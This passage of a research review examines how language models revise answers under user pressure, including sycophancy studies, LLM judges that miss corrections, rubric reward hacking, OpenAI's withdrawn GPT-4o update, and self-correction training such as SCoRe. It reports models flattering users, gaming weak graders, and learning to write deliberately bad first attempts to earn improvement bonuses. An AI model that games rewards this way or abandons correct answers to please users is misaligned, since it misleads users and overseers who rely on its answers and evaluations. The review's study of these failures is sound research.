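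|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

Qwen3 comes closest to the desired combination, since it yields much less than the others but updates only slightly less. Training can easily improve one rate at the expense of the other. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to resist pressure, its yielding on a fact-checking dataset fell by 32.9 points, but its updating on reference notes fell by 53.7. Measuring only yielding would have made this training look successful. Training the same model to accept evidence on mathematics problems raised updating by 15.0 points but also raised yielding by 11.7. Training for both goals reduced the trade-off, but each of the four models still failed to improve both rates together on at least one dataset.

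The two rates measure slightly less than their names suggest. The pressure message names an answer, so the first rate doesn't measure whether a model yields when a message only expresses doubt. A reference note can contain the right answer, which a model could copy without weighing the evidence. A model that adopted whatever answer it had just read would score high on both rates, as the two Llama models do.

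### Seeking approval or using information

There are two main explanations for why models give up right answers. One is that they seek the user's approval, because people rate agreement highly and training on their ratings rewards it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues for the other, that models generally revise their answers in response to new information in a conversation and give too much weight to users' unsupported claims.

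Psychologists make a similar distinction for people who conform to a group. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) explains that normative influence comes from wanting to be accepted, while informational influence comes from wanting to be accurate and can change what a person privately believes.

Shapira and colleagues took exam questions that four models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6) had answered correctly, and added a claim for a wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or textbook, than from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and another source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually chose the one backed by the more trustworthy source.

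The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's claim had a similar effect in both conditions, although models trying to please the user should have agreed less when the user couldn't see the answer. A separate task confirmed that the models could use the information about who would see their reply.

Other studies also found that models yield under little social pressure. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models an argument for a wrong answer without explicitly saying that the user disagreed. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers. Telling a model that it had written the argument raised the rate by 7.1 percentage points on average. In the study by Ma and colleagues, models accepted a reference note less often when the user presented it as a personal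 view. We would expect a model that was mainly trying to please the user to accept it more often.

Models also change their answers more when they are unsure, as a reasonable person would. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) therefore measures switching relative to how uncertain a model was about its first choice. In the moral scenarios, Huang and Zhang found that stating the opposite view had an effect 39.7 points larger when a model's own answers were fairly evenly split than when they all agreed. Uncertainty doesn't explain all of the effect, though, since Sonnet 5 still moved by 17.5 points on scenarios where it had given the same verdict all 21 times.

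Some evidence also supports the approval explanation. Shapira and colleagues found that an unsupported claim swayed models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. Their test with the private grader also has a weakness, because the prompt in both conditions stated that only factual correctness would affect the model's score. A habit of agreeing that a model learned from people's ratings might also persist when nobody is watching. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* adds that studies using questions with correct answers tend to treat conformity as a use of information and neglect social pressure.

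The two explanations are compatible, because one concerns what training rewarded and the other how the model processes a claim. Shapira and colleagues tested the second more directly in two open models by setting 1,000 of their billions of weights, all associated with sycophancy, to zero. The models yielded less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources, while general performance stayed close to the original. A search for weights involved in updating from reliable sources found about a third of the same 1,000, whereas repeating the sycophancy search on new examples found 70% to 85% of them. Sycophancy and updating from reliable sources therefore seem to share only some of their mechanisms.

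In a comparison of newer models on questions where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's suggestion 27% of the time. Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Counting only how often each model yields to users would make Opus look much better, but would miss that it also rejected most suggestions from the trustworthy source.

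### Asking further questions

Suppose a user tells a model that a treaty dates from 1494, and the model changes its answer from 1492 to match. Further questions can test how well the model has taken in the correction.

| Follow-up | Example | Sign of a weak revision | Why a good reply may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question in other words | "When did Spain and Portugal agree on the Tordesillas line?" | The model returns to 1492 | It can copy 1494 from earlier in the conversation |
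| A question about what follows | "How long after Columbus first set sail was that?" | "The same year" | It can calculate from 1494 without having any reason to accept that date |
| A counter-objection | "Actually, I think it was 1492." | The model agrees without evidence | It may resist every later correction, including good ones |

These questions have to come in the same conversation as the correction. A new chat normally starts without the correction, so a return to 1492 there doesn't show that the model failed to accept it, and a reply of 1494 doesn't show that it lasted.

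A changed answer can be short-lived even within one conversation. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), GPT-4o, now an old model, made a correct medical decision, and a simulated user then repeated the same kind of pressure for ten turns. Simply disagreeing changed the answer most often (22.7%), but usually only briefly. Naming a specific wrong answer changed it less often but for longer, and led to the lowest final accuracy, 84.1%.

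The first flip in that study typically came in rounds four to six. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models on other tasks, including personal choices with no wrong answer. In 84.0% of the cases where a model ended up adopting the user's answer, it had first done so right after the first push. A single follow-up may therefore be enough in some settings but miss most changes in others.

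*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) records whole sequences of answers and separates, for example, models that recover in the next round from those that never recover or keep switching. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks the model's support for its first answer, which can weaken even when the answer stays the same. But its score counts movement both towards and away from that answer, so a high score means instability, not necessarily a loss of support.

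It is harder for a model to pass a test by copying the feedback when the test checks what follows from a correction. In the logic puzzles that Choi and colleagues used, correcting one cell should help the model fix other cells that the feedback hadn't mentioned. With ordinary feedback messages, the rate of these further fixes eventually fell below 0.1.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) shows that different follow-ups can give conflicting results. The researchers gave models false facts through training or prompts, then tested whether the models used and defended them. One model, trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. When pressed, models abandoned false facts supplied only in the prompt. A user's correction is also only in the prompt, so models may abandon it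 just as easily, although they could be more likely to keep a true correction than a false fact.

A counter-objection needs a control in which the researcher asks for the answer again without objecting, because a model may return to its old answer without any pressure. Huang and Zhang placed a model's less usual answer in the conversation as if it were the current one. When the user then stated the opposite view, nine of ten models returned to their usual answer 32.5 to 76.8 points more often than without the objection, almost regardless of what the user's message said. A model that goes back to 1492 may therefore be returning to its usual answer rather than deferring to the user.

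A model that resists a counter-objection doesn't necessarily have a sound reason either. When Sonnet 4.6's previous answer included a full, correct calculation, the model abandoned that answer only 4 to 6 percentage points more often after an objection than without one. When the answer gave just the result and verdict, the increase was 17 to 32 points. But a calculation with a planted error also made the model more likely to keep the resulting wrong answer when the user disputed it. Under two kinds of dispute, the model still corrected the faulty calculation in 57% and 38% of replies, and abandoned the correct one in only 6% and 4%.

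A good test should include cases where the model ought to change its answer again. For example, the user could wrongly "correct" the treaty's date to 1493 and later quote a reliable source for 1494. *BeliefScope* (2026) varies evidence and pressure independently, which suits such comparisons. Asking the model why it changed its answer is less reliable, because the model can cite the evidence even when something else helped cause the change.

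## How judges and preference training reward the look of responsiveness

Preference training can reward a model for looking responsive even when it hasn't fixed the error. Suppose a user has said that the Treaty of Tordesillas dates from 1494, not 1492. One reply thanks the user, adds headings and background, and repeats 1492. Another changes only the date. A judge who doesn't check the date may pick the first reply, and a reward model trained on such choices may give higher scores to replies with thanks and headings. Training the language model on those scores then favours high-scoring replies, including ones that the reward model overrates.

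Some of the evidence for this comes from replies to criticism. The rest comes from answers in general, so applying it to revision is an inference.

### Judges that miss the correction

The most direct evidence on revision comes from Don-Yehiya and colleagues. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions, mostly on programming, mathematics and logic, and used Gemini 3 Flash to plant four kinds of error: a reversed cause and effect, a missing crucial detail, a swapped name or number, and an inverted condition. In one example, a database command for deleting inactive users lost its condition, so it would have deleted every user. People checked 64 of the 2,000 altered answers and found that the planted error had made 92% of them wrong.

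Gemini 3 Flash (the large model) and Qwen3-8B (the small one) revised each faulty answer twice, once after a simulated user's complaint that gave the fix and once after only a general request to improve the answer. The researchers did the same with 1,000 complaints from real conversations, after removing those that reflected personal taste. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each complaint and checked whether the fault was gone.

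Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the two revisions, this time without seeing the complaint, and picked the one it judged better. If both revisions fixed the fault, picking the one made without feedback isn't necessarily a mistake, so the last two rows of the table cover only the cases where the revision made with feedback fixed it and the other didn't.

| | Large model, planted errors | Small model, planted errors | Large model, real complaints | Small model, real complaints |
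|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault gone without feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% | 70% | 26% |
| Fault gone with feedback | 95.6% | 80.8% | 89% | 53% |
| Cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the fault | 205 | 574 | 215 | 274 |
| Judge preferred the fixed revision in those cases | 54.6% | 80.9% | 34% | 54% |

(For the small model and planted errors, the paper's text gives slightly lower rates than its tables, which are used here.)

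Feedback clearly helped both models, but the judge often failed to detect the improvement. It can detect such errors when the comparison is easier. It chose o3's original answers over versions with planted errors at least 96% of the time, when the two texts differed mainly in the error. Two separate revisions differ in many ways, so a single wrong word is easier to miss.

The 205 cases are also unusually hard, because the large model had failed to fix any of them by itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that models are bad at judging the same cases they are bad at correcting. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by the small model. Gemini picked the fixed revision 87.7% of the time when it had fixed the same fault without help, and 72.2% when it had needed feedback.

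The researchers also think the judge favours polish. In a further test, the large model revised its failed revisions a second time, both with and without the complaint. In 123 cases, only the version written with the complaint fixed the fault, and the judge preferred that version 34.2% of the time. A bias towards style would explain this, but that remains a guess because the researchers didn't vary the style while keeping the correction the same.

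The results for real complaints are much less certain. People labelled a sample to check the labels that recorded whether a fault was gone. Agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints, some of which don't specify what is wrong. The revision that the judge "wrongly" preferred may have been the better one in an unknown number of the real cases. The less dramatic 54.6% for planted errors is therefore more trustworthy than the 34% for real complaints.

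A user who made the complaint would know what to look for, so the result applies to LLM judges more than to users. The study also involved no training. Its judge would have given a reward model the wrong signal in many cases, but we don't know how much training on that signal would have changed a model.

### What people prefer

People's choice between replies can depend on the wording around a correction. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 participants conversations in which a user points out a chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had misstated a reservation time, invented a citation or given career advice based on gender stereotypes. Participants chose between two replies that made the same correction but apologised differently. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an explanatory one gave a cause, such as a missed time-zone difference, and an empathic one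 acknowledged the effect on the user.

Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall, but they preferred empathic ones in the stereotyped-advice scenario. Rote apologies ranked last in every scenario, though none of the differences in the invented-citation scenario was large enough to rule out chance. About half of the reasons given for choosing an explanatory apology mentioned the value of being told why the error had happened.

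In this study of replies to criticism, both replies made the same correction, so the participants' choices contain no information about which reply fixed the mistake. A reward model would still learn from those choices. It might learn to favour plausible causes, whether or not they are true, since participants couldn't check them. But the study can't show whether people would accept a good apology in place of a correction.

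The best-known early evidence on preference data comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), though it isn't specifically about criticism. Sharma and colleagues described pairs of replies by 23 features and estimated how each affected people's choices. Other things being equal, people somewhat preferred replies that matched the user's beliefs, and they also preferred truthful replies.

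Agreeing with the user is often right, so preferring agreement isn't necessarily a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore graded both how much a reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In a set of preferences collected by Anthropic, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie in agreeableness.

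The gaps were often, but not always, largest where agreement was appropriate. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These differences fit better with a preference that depends on who is choosing, what they see and what the researchers ask them to judge than with a general preference for flattery.

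Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when many claims in the training data are valid, rewarding agreement can be justified and still teach a model to agree in general. The same could happen with criticism. If most users who object are right, conceding will usually earn the higher score, and a model could learn to concede without checking the objection.

A grader's instructions can also increase inappropriate agreement. In one experiment, researchers picked values likely to make an LLM judge favour agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using judge instructions that either stressed or suppressed those values. Stressing them led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the result shows a possible effect of unlucky instructions rather than a typical one.

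### How training amplifies a small preference

Even a modest preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common name for preference training. Reward models commonly assume that the chance of someone preferring reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their scores:

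P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If people choose A 60% of the time, the scores must differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In an idealised form of training, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is its score and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Let p be the share of replies that agree with a user's false claim, and m₁ and m₀ the average values of e^(βr) for replies that agree and replies that don't. The share after training is

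p′ = p m₁ / [p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀]

Suppose a model correctly dates a treaty to 1494 but gives in 20% of the time when the user insists on 1492. Annotators prefer the replies that give in, but only by 60 to 40, so those replies score 0.41 and the others 0. With β = 1, m₁ is 1.5 and m₀ is 1, and the share of replies that give in rises to 27%. With β = 5, m₁ is about 7.6 and the share rises to 65%. If annotators had instead preferred the replies that kept the correct date by the same margin, the share at β = 5 would have fallen to 3%.

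If a model never gives in, p is 0 and training has nothing to amplify. Whether training makes giving in more or less common can also depend on β. Suppose a model has ten equally common replies that give in. Nine of them beat the firm reply 55% of the time, and the tenth is absurd and wins only 5% of the time. The ten score lower on average than the firm reply, so very gentle training makes giving in less common. With β = 1, the nine outweigh the tenth and giving in becomes more common.

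Shapira and colleagues then used publicly available reward models to score replies to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user responded to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that kept to the facts. The replies that went along had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user had asked "Are you sure?" Only the "Are you sure?" prompts involve revision after criticism, and the criticism in them is mistaken.

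The researchers had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. The reward models therefore pushed in the right direction on most prompts but in the wrong direction on a large minority.

As a remedy, the paper derives the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it, but doesn't test the penalty. The penalty would apply only when a model agrees with a false claim, so someone has to know which claims are false. Penalizing all agreement would discourage models from accepting good corrections.

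### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

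The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the release on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training and to the model's system prompt.

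This is a developer's early assessment of its own mistake. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI didn't measure how much each change contributed. The account also doesn't describe how the model revised answers after criticism. It is still a rare documented case of a developer judging a deployed model to be a mistake even though users rated it well.

### Meeting the rubric without giving a better answer

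*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics are harder to satisfy with appearances because the grader has to check specific requirements. The study used single answers, not revisions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with a reward equal to the weighted share of criteria that an LLM grader marked as met. Three stronger models also graded the answers, but their verdicts weren't used in training.

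With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the reward rose much faster than the grades given by three stronger models. The researchers looked at criteria that the grader had started to mark as met since the last check. On medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical grading errors included marking a criterion as met when the answer had only one of two required elements, treating an unstated point as stated, and accepting a related topic in place of the specific claim.

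A better grader didn't solve the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. In the medical test with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

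Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to checking correctness or penalising unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The researchers haven't shown that this imbalance caused the decline, though the trained model's answers did become longer and contain more false claims. The judges without the rubric aren't a perfect standard either, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a strong LLM judge can overlook errors when it compares whole answers.

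Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, measure a more specific failure they call vacuous credit, in which the grader marks a requirement as met although the answer omits it entirely. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader credits it with asking.

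The share of the reward that is vacuous is

v = (1/P) Σ wₖ mₖ eₖ

The sum covers criteria that require the answer to include or do something. Criterion k has weight wₖ, mₖ is 1 if the grader marks it as met, eₖ is 1 if the required content is completely missing, and P is the total credit available. For example, if three such criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the grader marks all of them as met but the content for the second is completely missing, the answer scores 1.0, of which 0.3 is vacuous.

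Fan and Yoon tested how far credit depends on content by having GPT-5.5 delete whatever met the requirement from 1,000 answers that a grader had accepted. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, those rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. So deleting the required content instead lowered them by only 11 and 25 percentage points, assuming that GPT-5.5 deleted all of it.

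Such errors matter in training because common methods compare several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Suppose one answer asks for the patient's location and scores 0.6. Another doesn't ask but scores 0.7, including 0.3 of credit without substance behind it. Training would reinforce the second answer, although it deserves only 0.4. Fan and Yoon's remedy limits credit for each criterion to the lowest of three scores, which measure whether the answer meets the requirement, whether the content is there, and whether evidence supports it.

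Neither of these studies used revisions, but the deletion test would be easy to adapt to them. A researcher could take a revision that a judge accepts, put the old error back and leave the apology and new layout in place. If the judge still accepts the revision, the judge's approval didn't depend on the correction.

### Scoring one reply or comparing two

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, trace the problem to scoring replies one at a time. They argue that whether a revision is principled depends on how the model's position changed between two turns and why. When a user is displeased, people prefer the reply that ends the displeasure, so the reward model learns to favour giving in. They see "no straightforward way" to prevent this while training relies on preferences for individual replies.

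In its example, a user plans to put an emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The model warns against this, the user replies "You're being too cautious", and the model then endorses the plan. A scorer that saw only the model's second reply couldn't detect that the model had dropped its warning.

The paper also reports a small test of contested claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81.4% of 100. Human coders judged only 18.4% of Claude's revisions and 11.2% of GPT-4o's to be principled. These low figures partly reflect the test's design. The user's second message never contained new evidence, so the model had to find its own reason to change its answer. The coding rules also mixed tone with substance by not counting any revision framed by an apology as principled. In about a third of the conversations with Claude,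 the user's claim was broadly correct.

The claim about single replies is too strong if taken literally. A reward model can process the whole conversation before scoring the last reply, so its score can reflect the language model's earlier answer and whether the user gave any evidence. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, ordinary reward models of this kind favoured the factual replies on most prompts.

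Checking only the final answer can also reward good revision, if the training conversations include both good and bad criticism. Suppose the user's objection to the treaty's date is right in half of the conversations and wrong in the rest, and a reply earns one point for 1494 and none for any other year. A model that always gives in and one that never does both average 0.5 points. To do better, a model has to know the date or tell good objections from bad ones. The argument by Vishwarupe and colleagues is stronger for questions of value, which have no answer key.

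Comparing turns isn't enough by itself either. The simplest comparison subtracts the draft's score from the revision's to reward improvement, but this subtracts the same number from every revision of a given draft, so their ranking stays the same. Suppose a scorer gives 0.5 to a draft that says 1492, 0.7 to an apology that repeats 1492, and 0.6 to a plain correction. The apology gains 0.2 and the correction 0.1, so the apology still ranks higher.

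What the scorer sees and what it has to decide probably matter more. In the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the draft, the revision and a complaint that stated the fix, and was asked whether a planted error was gone. Its verdicts agreed well with people's. When the same model had to pick the better of two revisions without the complaint, it often chose the one that was still wrong.

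Vishwarupe and colleagues make a similar proposal, despite their doubts about current training. They suggest reward models that account for why a reply changed, and an explicit rule to revise only in response to new evidence or argument. They advise against training directly on their score, because a model could learn to mention opposing views by rote, or to reject even decisive evidence because doing so looks principled.

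## Training models to make real corrections

Developers can teach a model to correct itself through supervised fine-tuning, in which they pair wrong answers with right ones and train the model to imitate the change. But models trained this way often learn to leave their answers almost unchanged.

### What models learn from examples of corrections

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues studied this problem in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. After every answer, right or wrong, they used a standard prompt to tell the model that there might be an error and ask for a corrected solution. All figures in the table are percentages of the test problems. The last row is the researchers' own method, SCoRe.

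| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones prevented most of the changes from right to wrong but hardly increased the changes from wrong to right. Adding pairs in which both answers were right should teach a model when to leave an answer alone, but it stopped the model from correcting anything. Edit-distance ratios (edits divided by the combined length of both versions) fit this pattern. The untrained model sometimes rewrote much of its answer, while the fine-tuned models made mostly small edits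 or none.

Kumar and colleagues identify two problems with training a model on examples of corrections. First, the examples contain the original model's mistakes, but the trained model makes different ones. During training, it got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers but worse at correcting its own. Second, a model can do well on the training tasks by giving its best answer first and repeating it, without learning to find an error. Using fresh examples from the current model solves the first problem but not the second.

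### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, which a program scores as right or wrong. In its ordinary form, this also failed to teach correction, because both attempts improved but the gap between them didn't. SCoRe therefore has two stages:

1. Only the second attempt earns a reward. A penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written, so the model has to improve the second attempt by itself.
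2. Both attempts earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus for improving on the first.

If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two attempts (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the second attempt's reward in stage two is

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

with α = 10. For the date of the Treaty of Tordesillas, this gives:

| First answer, then second | Reward for the first | Reward for the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1494, then 1494 (right to right) | 1 | 1 + 10 × 0 = 1 |
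| 1492, then 1494 (wrong to right) | 0 | 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 |
| 1494, then 1492 (right to wrong) | 1 | 0 + 10 × (−1) = −10 |
| 1492, then 1493 (wrong to wrong) | 0 | 0 + 10 × 0 = 0 |

After a right first answer, a second answer earns 1 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong. After a wrong first answer, it earns 11 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In both cases a right second answer earns 11 points more than a wrong one, so the bonus doesn't change which second answer is best. It mainly makes the second attempt count much more than the first.

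The untrained model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between the first and second attempts, while the accuracy of the model trained with SCoRe rose by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from breaking fewer right answers and only 1.2 from additional repairs. The trained model repaired 14.5% of its wrong first answers, up from about 10%, but it had fewer wrong answers to repair. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, most of the improvement came from repairs. A version of Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe solved 52.4% of these tasks on the first attempt and 64.6% on the second.

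The gain between attempts on mathematics fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. Both seem to help, but these differences amount to only 11 and 9 of the 500 test problems.

SCoRe was one of the first methods to produce a clear gain without outside feedback, but researchers have since improved on it. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports that SCoRe's rewrites often ran out of space before finishing, and proposes continuing from part of the first attempt. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, retrained SCoRe on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. The SCoRe versions averaged 53.2% and 31.5% across nine benchmarks after their first answers were challenged. Abbasloo and Cheng's own method, which trains a model to judge objections, reached 55.9% and 37.8%.

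### When a small model repeats its code

SCoRe's first stage works only if a model's second answers differ enough from its first. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, found that they don't always. When Qwen2.5-1.5B's second program was wrong, the edit-distance ratio was at most 0.05 in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two models come from different developers, so size may not be the only reason for the gap. A revision with a ratio of 0.05 could also still contain a real fix, since that ratio allows 50 edits between two 500-character programs.

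When Cho and colleagues applied SCoRe to the small model, its reward fell to zero. They suspected that because the second answer was nearly a copy of the first, training couldn't change one without changing the other. The penalty for changing the first answer then grew out of control. To test this, they first fine-tuned the model to give two different answers and then applied SCoRe, and training no longer collapsed.

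Their replacement drops the special penalty and gives both attempts a single reward:

R = γr₁ + (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests each program passes, so partial improvements count. With γ = 0, only improvement counts, and the model learned to lower its first score. With γ = 1, the first score cancels out, and the model didn't learn to correct itself. Cho and colleagues chose γ = 0.5.

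On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, the trained Qwen model solved 45.0% on the first attempt and 54.2% on the second, and it broke only 1.8% of the programs. On two sets of tasks not used in training, the three small models gained about 2 to 6 points between attempts.

The chosen reward can still favour a wrong first answer. With γ = 0.5, it simplifies to r₂ − 0.5r₁, so two right answers get a reward of 0.5, but a wrong answer followed by a right one gets 1. A model that could fix a deliberate mistake more than half the time would therefore get more reward on average by making one. Qwen showed no clear sign of this, since its first answers were nearly as good as those of a comparison model whose training held the first answer fixed (46.4%). A model that is better at correcting itself might be more likely to learn to make deliberate mistakes.

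### Deliberately weak first answers

SCoRe has some protection against this trick because each attempt earns only its own reward. A wrong first answer gets 0, even if the second earns 11. If the model instead earned the sum for both attempts, changing 1492 to 1494 would earn 11 points, while answering 1494 both times would earn only 2.

*MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of sharing a bonus across the whole conversation. Its seven-billion-parameter model is given an image of a chart and writes code to reproduce it, then revises the code after receiving the result or an error message. The table compares several ways of rewarding the model. Chart scores run from 0 to 100, and the other figures are percentages.

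| What training rewards | First code runs | First chart score | Second chart score | Charts improved | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt | 91.8 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4 | 46.9 |
| Second attempt, plus a bonus for improvement | 64.5 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5 | 0.3 |
| The same, plus half the first attempt's score | 96.5 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2 | 55.6 |
| Several second attempts at one shared first attempt | 91.7 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
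| Shared first attempt, then ordinary training on both | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1 | 21.6 |

With the bonus, the share of charts that improved rose from 3.4% to 87.5%, but the final charts were only 0.4 points better because the model had learned to start with bad code. Anyone who looked only at improvement between attempts would have picked this version as the best at self-correction. Counting the first attempt's score stopped the model from starting badly on purpose, but it then repeated its code more than half the time.

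The fourth method compares several revisions of the same first attempt. A worse first attempt can't give any of them an advantage, so this removes the incentive to make the first attempt worse. Following this method with ordinary training on both attempts produced the best final charts, although 8.2% of charts still got worse when revised.

### Rewarding criticism that leads to better answers

Developers can also train the model that writes the criticism. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, had a critic write four critiques of each answer. The model that had written the answer then produced five revisions from each critique, and an LLM judge compared every revision with the original. A critique's reward is

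(1/M) Σ s

where M is the number of revisions and s is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. If three revisions win, one ties and one loses, the critique earns 3.5/5, or 0.7.

On school mathematics problems, this training raised the accuracy of answers revised using Llama 3 8B's critiques from 58.1% to 71.0%. Before revision, the answers were right 42.1% of the time. Training the critic on a judge's preferences between critiques, without looking at revisions, raised the accuracy of revised answers to only 60.8%.

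People's preferences between critiques were also a poor guide to how useful the critiques were. Of Yu and colleagues' three comparison critics, people liked the preference-trained critic's critiques best, but all three critics led to revisions of similar quality. The preference-trained critic's critiques were often thorough but gave vague suggestions.

A critic could game this reward by asking for changes that please the judge, such as a neater layout, without finding the fault. The accuracy results are therefore better evidence than the judge's preferences. They suggest that the critic learned to do more than improve appearances, at least where answers can be checked.

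### Learning from a teacher or a user

In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained models to use outside criticism. A student model tries a problem, and if it fails, a teacher model with access to the solution gives a hint. The student earns 1 point if it reaches the right answer within a fixed number of turns and 0 otherwise. The teacher can be a copy of the same model, since its advantage comes from having the solution. In tests of the setup, teachers gave away the answer in about 0.3% of cases.

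After this training on mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at solving hard mathematics problems with a teacher. Its scores with a teacher also rose outside mathematics, from 42% to 56% on language puzzles, from 33.3% to 37.0% on competitive programming and from 20.5% to 23.6% on abstract visual puzzles. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers hardly changed these scores.

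On one equation, the untrained model repeated its wrong answer after each of two hints, and showed no reasoning the second time. The trained model changed its assumptions after each hint and solved the problem on the third attempt. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a 2025 model, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

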